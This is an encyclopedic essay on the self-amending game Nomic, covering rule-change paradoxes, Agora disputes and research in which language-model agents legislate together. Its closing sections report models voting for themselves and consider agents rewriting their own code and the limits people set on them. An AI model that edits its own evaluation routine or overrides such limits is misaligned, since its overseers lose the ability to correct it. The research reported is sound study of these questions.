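Gardner argued that players who adopt a rule that will cause an automatic change have not voted for that change, even indirectly. His example was a proposal to create Rule X, under which Rule Y is repealed if some condition is met. Players who expect the condition never to be met might agree unanimously to this conditional without agreeing to the repeal of Y.

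Gardner did not think his case was conclusive, and he knew of no Nomic that had accepted it. The founders of Nomic World had assumed the opposite, and later games inherited the assumption. Rule 116, which he does not discuss, also counts against his view, because it requires only that a rule permit the change, and Rule X explicitly provides for the repeal of Y. Rule 104 does not clearly forbid such a repeal, because its voting requirement covers changes that someone has proposed. Gardner is probably right about the kind of change Suber had in mind, but the text does not rule out other kinds.

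If a rule can change other rules, players could adopt, in a single vote, a rule that rewrites the rest of the game without further votes. Agora permits such rules but limits them by power level, so a rule of power 1 cannot rewrite a rule of power 3.

### The true state and the recorded state

Players also disagree about what happens when everyone overlooks a mistake. Blaheta's *Pragmatism and Platonism* distinguished two approaches. Under the Platonic approach, the rules determine the state of the game whatever the players believe, and players must correct any record that differs. Under the pragmatic approach, the recorded state stands, though whoever broke the rule may face a penalty. Blaheta compared the first to chess, where players put a misplaced piece back as if nothing had happened, and the second to bridge, which has rules for what to do after someone glimpses another player's cards.

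A mistake in Nomic may change the rules, which can make it harder to undo than a wrong move in chess. Suppose five people are playing by the 1982 rules, under which rule changes need a unanimous vote until the players amend that requirement, and everyone believes that one player, Ellis, has quit. The other four vote unanimously for majority rule and then pass 20 more changes by three votes to one. Months later, they find that Ellis's resignation was invalid. On the Platonic reading, Ellis was still an eligible voter and did not vote for majority rule, so it never passed. The 20 later changes therefore needed unanimity and failed too, and the players have spent months following rules that were never in force. On the pragmatic reading, all 21 changes stand.

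Blaheta argued that a game needs both approaches, using a similar case in which everyone wrongly thought a player had left months before. He thought players should correct a misreported vote as if the right result had been reported originally, but leave the mistaken departure alone, because recalculating months of quorums, taxes and votes would be nearly impossible. He drafted a ruleset that labels each rule with one of the two approaches. Other games chose just one. Rule 101 of Radio Free Nomic, for example, is Platonic, because it says that an action that breaks the rules has no effect on the game.

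Agora's solution is ratification. If a player publishes certain kinds of official report, such as the result of a vote, and nobody disputes the report for two weeks, the rules change the state of the game to what it would have been had the report been true. This gives players the convenience of the pragmatic reading but is still Platonic, because the record prevails only because a rule gives it that effect. Ratifying a document changes the rules themselves only if the document explicitly sets out the changes or the resulting text, so players sometimes ratify a whole ruleset, as they did in May 2025 with the one dated November 19, 2024.

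A strict Platonist could still worry that the rule on ratification had never validly passed, in which case no ratification had worked. ais523 mentions a similar worry, one player's theory that some error had emptied Agora's list of players years earlier. ais523 thought this very unlikely, but the players took corrective action just in case.

### The Black Repeals

In April 1994 Agora's players could not agree whether they still had any rules. Vlad (1999), an early player, reconstructed the episode from notes and memory because few records from the period survive.

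Agora had begun to reward players for circulating drafts of their proposals. Ronald Kunne, who opposed the reward, drafted 165 proposals, each repealing one rule. He also obtained a ruling that the limit on the number of proposals had no force. He expected the repeals to fail and the reward for the drafts to win him the game. A defeated proposal lost its author points according to the margin, so he voted for his own repeals to reduce the penalty. Some players also voted for them out of mischief, and many others didn't vote because they were busy with the end of the semester. Every repeal received more votes for than against, and the whole ruleset seemed to have been repealed, apart from a few rules that needed a larger majority.

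Some players challenged the legality of the repeals. Others accepted them and wanted to rebuild, or thought the game had to start again. A judge could not easily settle the dispute, because anyone who thought the repeals were valid also thought the repeals had abolished the judges. Vlad and another player each proposed restoring the old rules, but admitted their proposals could have no force within the game and would depend on everyone's agreement.

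A player then asked for a judgment that the repeals were invalid because they lacked titles, which the rules required. Kunne's side replied that nobody had ever enforced this requirement, that other recent proposals had lacked titles too, and that a text such as "Repeal Rule 201" could serve as its own title. The judge ruled against the repeals. Vlad writes that nobody seriously opposed the decision because it offered a way out.

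The judge ruled that the repeals were void because the proposals lacked titles, but the judge had authority to rule only if the repeals had in fact failed. If the missing titles did void the repeals, the judge still had that authority. If they didn't, the players resumed a game they had just repealed, and its rules had force again because the players accepted them, as Suber's direct acceptance theory would predict. The episode doesn't show which happened. But the players supported a ruling based on a technicality nobody had enforced before, even though enforcing it strictly would have threatened other untitled proposals. This fits Suber's view that people accept a change more readily when it appears to follow the existing procedure.

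### A paradox as a weapon

In 2013 a player called Fool tried to take over Agora with a logical argument. At the time, players could create "promises", documents whose authors could set conditions for destroying them. Fool wrote two, and could destroy the first if the second was destructible. Fool could destroy the second if this statement was true: if the first is destructible, then Fool can remove all the other players and nobody else can join.

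If the first promise is indestructible, the conditional attached to the second is true, because in classical logic an "if" statement with a false first half is true. That makes the second promise destructible, and therefore the first as well, which is a contradiction. So the first promise must be destructible, which makes the second destructible, and the conditional must be true. Fool can therefore remove everyone else. This is a version of Curry's paradox, and the same argument would "prove" anything Fool put in the second half of the conditional.

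ais523, the judge, found that the removals had failed. One reason was that destroying a promise required four days' notice, and Fool had not waited. ais523 also rejected the method, arguing that Agora's rules permit and forbid actions and do not work like statements in a proof. Suppose one rule lets players create and destroy a token, while a more powerful rule forbids destroying it. If the first rule were a single statement, the ban would make it false as a whole, and players would have no reason to think they could create tokens. In practice, everyone would agree that they could. ais523's argument supports Suber's reply that courts do not treat everything deducible from valid law as law.

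If Fool had succeeded, ais523 would no longer have been a player and could not have given a valid judgment, but ais523 expected the reasoning to settle the matter anyway. Agora's players have also made a rule about which inferences count. Rule 217 currently allows only "direct, forward reasoning" from definitions in the rules, and under it, showing that denying a statement leads to an absurdity does not prove the statement.

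### Other ways to run the game

Imperial Nomic replaces the vote with one person's decision. In one version, an emperor accepts or rejects each proposal and may enact, modify or remove rules at any time. This avoids disputes about counting votes, but the puzzle about self-amendment remains. As with Parliament, a rule that no emperor may repeal is binding only if the power to make rules is self-embracing (able to limit itself irrevocably) rather than continuing (unable to do so).

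The players in InterNomic were themselves games of Nomic. Its judgment archive opens in September 1996 with a case that Ackanomic brought and Imperial Nomic 14 judged. Ackanomic, Agora and Fascist 14 had voted for a proposal, and Thring had abstained. The rules required every vote cast to be in favor, and the judge agreed that the proposal had passed. A member game's own rules could change while it was playing InterNomic, so a dispute within that game could presumably have cast doubt on its InterNomic vote.

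Whenever someone wins BlogNomic, a new "dynasty" begins and the players repeal everything except a core ruleset. Agora has cleared out rules less regularly. In a thesis on Agora's ruleset, ais523 (2009) counted 1,142 repealed rules and observed that mass repeals, such as one in August 2006, usually came when the rules had grown too complicated for the number of players.

Regular resets do not help when the fault is in the core rules. In 2011, problems in BlogNomic's core rules blocked proposals, and nobody played for several weeks. Agora players then "invaded", partly for fun and partly to fix the game, which led to a new dispute over an illegal move. In the discussion under BlogNomic's *Okay, look* (2011), some players wanted to agree on a state of the game and move on. Another, scshunt, argued that players of Nomic have no authority higher than their rules, and that if a game locks up,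 they should admit it and start "a new, suspiciously identical one".

Resets may also make changing the rules seem less important. A player complained in BlogNomic's *Call for Judgment* (2022) that seven of the eleven players other than the emperor had proposed nothing in the first two weeks of a dynasty. The player wondered whether the dynasty felt so much like a board game that people were trying to win it under its existing rules.

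Some groups run Nomic through code repositories, where a proposal is an edit to shared files and accepting the edit changes the rules. In a related game, Nomyx, the rules are program code that a computer executes. Software can block an illegal move immediately, so fewer mistakes go unnoticed, but it enforces any mistake in the code. It also doesn't guarantee that the recorded state will match the rules. In Nomic World's third game, one player noticed that the rules set no limit on calls for judgment and made 919 of them, which crashed the server. The others could restart it only by erasing the calls, although every one had been legal. By then, another player had judged some of the calls and earned enough points to win, and the players never settled whether the win counted.

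## Nomic in the study of self-modifying programs and AI agents

Suber expected players to keep their rules on a word processor, but in *Nomic* he warned them about handing more of the game to a program. The program "should be as easy to modify as the rules of the game", or the trouble of rewriting it will discourage players from changing the rules. Programmers can also unknowingly give the software decisions that belong to the players. Suber mentions seemingly clerical tasks such as renumbering rules after an amendment, computing scores and working out who plays next.

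Rule 202 is ambiguous about rounding in games by mail, so a programmer has to write one formula or the other before anyone has asked a Judge to choose. Suber held that a programmer who simply chooses a reading "usurps the power of the game Judge". He wanted the Judge to have the final say over the program's results, unless the players had changed the Judge's role. Someone must therefore be able to correct the program whenever the Judge overrules it.

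Softmax's *Nomic Fable*, an online league in which AI programs play Nomic, uses a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) as the judge. Three players take turns proposing changes, debate them and decide by majority vote. The judge model enacts the changes that pass and carries out the whole rulebook every turn. Nobody has to reprogram the game after a rule change, because the model works from the new text. But the model settles every ambiguity as it goes, whereas Suber's Judge rules only on disputes.

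The league's players have good reason to change the rules, since their opening game is mostly luck. Every turn, a random player scores the roll of a twelve-sided die, which averages 6.5 points, while a successful proposal scores the roll of a six-sided die, which averages 3.5. A player wins by reaching 40 points, a threshold the players can amend.

### Organisms, societies and Nomic

A program that rewrote itself whenever the players passed a rule would meet Suber's first demand. Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025) discuss Nomic in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, which is mainly about how organisms and societies change the rules that govern their own behavior. They want mathematics and programs that can represent such changes, including changes to the rules for changing rules.

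They quote Suber's statement of the paradox and propose to dissolve it by introducing time, as putting dates in the rules does. For example, the equation *S* = ⟨*a*, *b*, *S*⟩ defines *S* partly as itself. Read as an instruction (do *a*, do *b*, then start again), it produces *a*, *b*, *a*, *b* and so on. They also describe a calculus in which an expression that contradicts itself, much as the Liar does, alternates endlessly between two values. Self-amendment is simpler because it involves no such alternation. When Nomic players replace unanimity with majority rule, nothing in either rule sends them back to unanimity.

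Abramsky and colleagues also sort changes by level. They call a change in the things that make up a system "variation", a change in the model that defines how those things behave "innovation", and a change in the language of the model "transformation". In Nomic, gaining points would be variation, and amending the scoring rule would be innovation. Changing Rule 103, which defines a rule-change, perhaps comes closest to transformation.

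The fit is loose, because Nomic keeps its rule of change on the same list as its other rules, in the same ordinary English. Adding levels also leads back to Suber's dilemma about the highest rule of change. Abramsky and colleagues suggest working with models and languages that can modify themselves. They point out that the designers of most programming languages deliberately prevent a program from changing its code while it runs. Nomic inspired one language, Nomsu, whose name combines "Nomic" and "Suber", according to Nomsu's *The Game of Nomic* (2018).

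They summarize only half of Suber's warning about programming Nomic. They report that a program able to check moves would need continual modification to keep up with the rules, which makes writing it as difficult as playing the game. They omit his concern about who decides what the rules mean. A program that updated itself perfectly after every vote would still have to choose a reading of Rule 202.

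The biological examples bear more directly on what makes a changing game the same game. Moths can remember what they learned as caterpillars, even though metamorphosis destroys and rebuilds almost the entire brain. Abramsky and colleagues think a living self persists because lasting structures of information guide its cells while its material is replaced. A group that broke its rules but kept its players, scores and customs would arguably pass this biological test, though by Suber's legal test it would be playing a new game unless the players' acceptance repaired the break.

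### Language models as lawmakers

Several researchers have had groups of language models make rules together. Such an experiment tests self-amendment only if the models can also change the rule for changing rules.

In *NomicLaw* (2025), Hota and Jokinen gave ten open models, which anyone can download, four legal dilemmas about AI, including a self-driving car's collision and a symphony composed by AI. In each of five rounds, every model proposed a rule for the dilemma, argued for it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. The models could not change the procedure or scoring. Hota and Jokinen list amendment cycles and appeals among the features of real legislatures that they left out.

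In the mixed groups, all ten models played together six times for each dilemma, for a total of 24 runs and 120 rounds. Thirty rounds ended undecided. Of the other 90, DeepSeek-R1 won 21 and Llama 2 won 16, while Gemma 3 and Llama 3 won one each. If the models had been equally successful, each would have won about nine, and a result this uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the ranking is of little use for judging the leading models of late 2026.

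Models voted for themselves more often in uniform groups of five copies of one model than in mixed groups of ten. The rate ranged from 3% for Gemma 3 to 44% for Llama 3 in mixed groups, and reached 87% for Llama 2 and 74% for Qwen 3 in uniform groups. Hota and Jokinen conclude that diversity discourages self-voting, but group size also differed. A model voting at random would choose itself 10% of the time in a group of ten and 20% in a group of five. This difference cannot explain rates as high as Llama 2's, but it makes the size of the diversity effect uncertain.

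Another of their comparisons depends entirely on group size. They report that voting networks were denser in uniform groups, with 25% of the possible links between agents, than in mixed groups, with 11%. Each agent casts one vote, so five agents produce five of 20 possible links (25%) and ten agents produce ten of 90 (11%), however they vote.

A winning proposal earned 10 points, while a tied or undecided vote earned each agent 5. If all ten agents voted for themselves, they would collect 50 points in total, five times what the group earned from a clear decision. In a real game of Nomic, the players could have voted to change this scoring, either to stop rewarding deadlock or to reward it more.

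Peter Romero's *Scale-Dependent Collective Adaptation in Self-Amending LLM Societies* (2026) comes closer to Suber's game. Romero had models of several sizes from two families play Nomic, with rules of play that were "themselves subject to collective amendment". In Suber's game, those rules include the voting rule. Romero found that groups' ability to adapt did not consistently improve with model size. According to PulseAugur's *LLM societies show mid-scale optimum for collective adaptation*, a summary of the paper, mid-sized models adopted rules most effectively, while small models made few rules. Larger models tended to vote restrictively or fall into deadlock, especially in groups of mixed sizes.

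Deadlock in Nomic is not necessarily the players' fault, since the opening unanimity rule also stalled human players in Nomic World's first game. The number of rules adopted is an ambiguous measure of success, because a group that approved every proposal would score highest.

### Constitutions with a fixed vote

In two other studies from 2026, agents could amend or repeal the rules they had made, but the experimenters did not let them change the voting rule.

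In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) started groups of six agents with a blank constitution. The agents, all running on the same model, gathered resources on a grid, contributed to a common pool or traded goods. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two additions, modifications or repeals, and a proposal passed if it received more votes for than against. The experimenters' software counted the votes and would have kept applying majority rule even if the agents had adopted a rule requiring unanimity.

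The agents saw the current rules whenever they voted, so they could also have frozen their constitution by adopting a rule requiring everyone to vote against all amendments. This would have worked for as long as they obeyed the rule, without changing how the software counted votes.

Every rule in these constitutions depended on obedience in the same way, because the rules were only text for the agents to read. In 29 of the 30 groups, the final constitution included administrative penalties, such as cutting an agent's share of resources, but nothing in the simulation carried them out. These penalties suggest that the groups were willing to legislate sanctions on their own members. Niranjani and colleagues, however, conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to do so, emphasizing that no group proposed costly punishment, in which one agent pays to reduce another's wealth.

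Niranjani and colleagues compared these groups with others that had to follow a fixed constitution, which an automated search had produced in advance. When the common pool multiplied contributions by 1.5, groups under the fixed constitution scored 0.472 on a measure of productivity, survival and conflict, and the self-governing groups scored 0.376. When the multiplier was 0.75, so that contributing destroyed value, the self-governing groups scored 0.536 and groups under the fixed constitution scored 0.477, which was lower than groups with no constitution. Rules that suit the conditions clearly help, but the multiplier never changed during a run, so no group had to amend an established constitution because its circumstances had changed.

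In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), Rehm had agents write laws that took effect automatically. Five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds and starved if their catch and savings did not cover their needs. They proposed laws as short programs and enacted them by majority vote. A law could limit catches, move resources or expel agents, and the agents could later amend or repeal it. Rehm contrasts this with NomicLaw, where the winning rules are not executed.

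Laws could not change the voting rule, but they could change the electorate, because expelling an agent also removed a voter. The agents could even have reached one-person rule by expelling everyone else, since the software required only that one agent remain. That requirement and a ban on creating or destroying resources were part of a software layer that no vote could alter. This layer resembles the immutable shell that Suber's German correspondent wanted around Nomic, except that the agents could not ignore it.

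Rehm varied the rule of change from outside. In one version, a single agent could enact any valid law without a vote, and the software prevented laws from expelling that agent. When the fishery could no longer feed all five agents, the community lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 15% of runs under this dictator, compared with 2.5% under majority rule. With 40 runs of each, the difference was not statistically significant. The dictators also enacted slightly fewer laws per run than the voting groups.

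Another of Rehm's experiments bears on Gardner's argument that players who adopt a conditional rule have not voted for its effect. Rehm tested two versions of a law, one that expelled an agent immediately and one that did so in a later round. Agents approved the immediate version 8% of the time when the ballot named the agent to be expelled, and the delayed version 55% of the time when the ballot showed no effects. Most understood what they were voting on, since two-thirds of those who saw the delayed version mentioned expulsion in their reasons. The result supports Gardner's premise but has no bearing on his reading of Suber's rules.

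### One agent rewriting itself

A comparison with Nomic can hide how voting on shared rules differs from rewriting one's own code. A Nomic player with a bad proposal has to win votes for it, and a Judge may later reject her reading of it. An agent free to rewrite its own code can propose and approve a change without persuading anyone.

Nomic players also keep their own judgment when they change the rules. If they adopt majority rule and it works badly, they can see the mistake as well as they could before the vote. An agent that rewrites the code it uses to evaluate changes may no longer be able to recognize that the last change was bad. A Nomic rule would have to change what the players believed or wanted to have the same effect.

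Groups of language models can fall somewhere in between. Before each new vote, Niranjani and colleagues' agents read the rules they had already adopted, and even a short text can greatly affect a model's vote. When Rehm asked agents to approve their own expulsion from a failing fishery, 91% agreed after reading a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% agreed after reading one about self-interest. Rehm wrote those notes, but a group could adopt a rule with similar wording and so influence its own later votes.

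The paradox of self-amendment does not carry over easily to a single program. Ross and Suber disagreed about what gives a new rule its authority, but a computer runs whatever code it has, so a program that overwrites its update routine does not need the old routine to make the new one valid. The program can still abolish its power to amend itself by installing a routine that rejects every update. Nomic players who had done the equivalent could agree to bring back the old Rule 203, but the program might need someone else to restore its old routine.

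If people allow an agent to rewrite itself only within certain limits, they have to decide whether it also has the authority to rewrite those limits. Suber answered the equivalent question for Nomic in Rule 115, which permits self-amendment.
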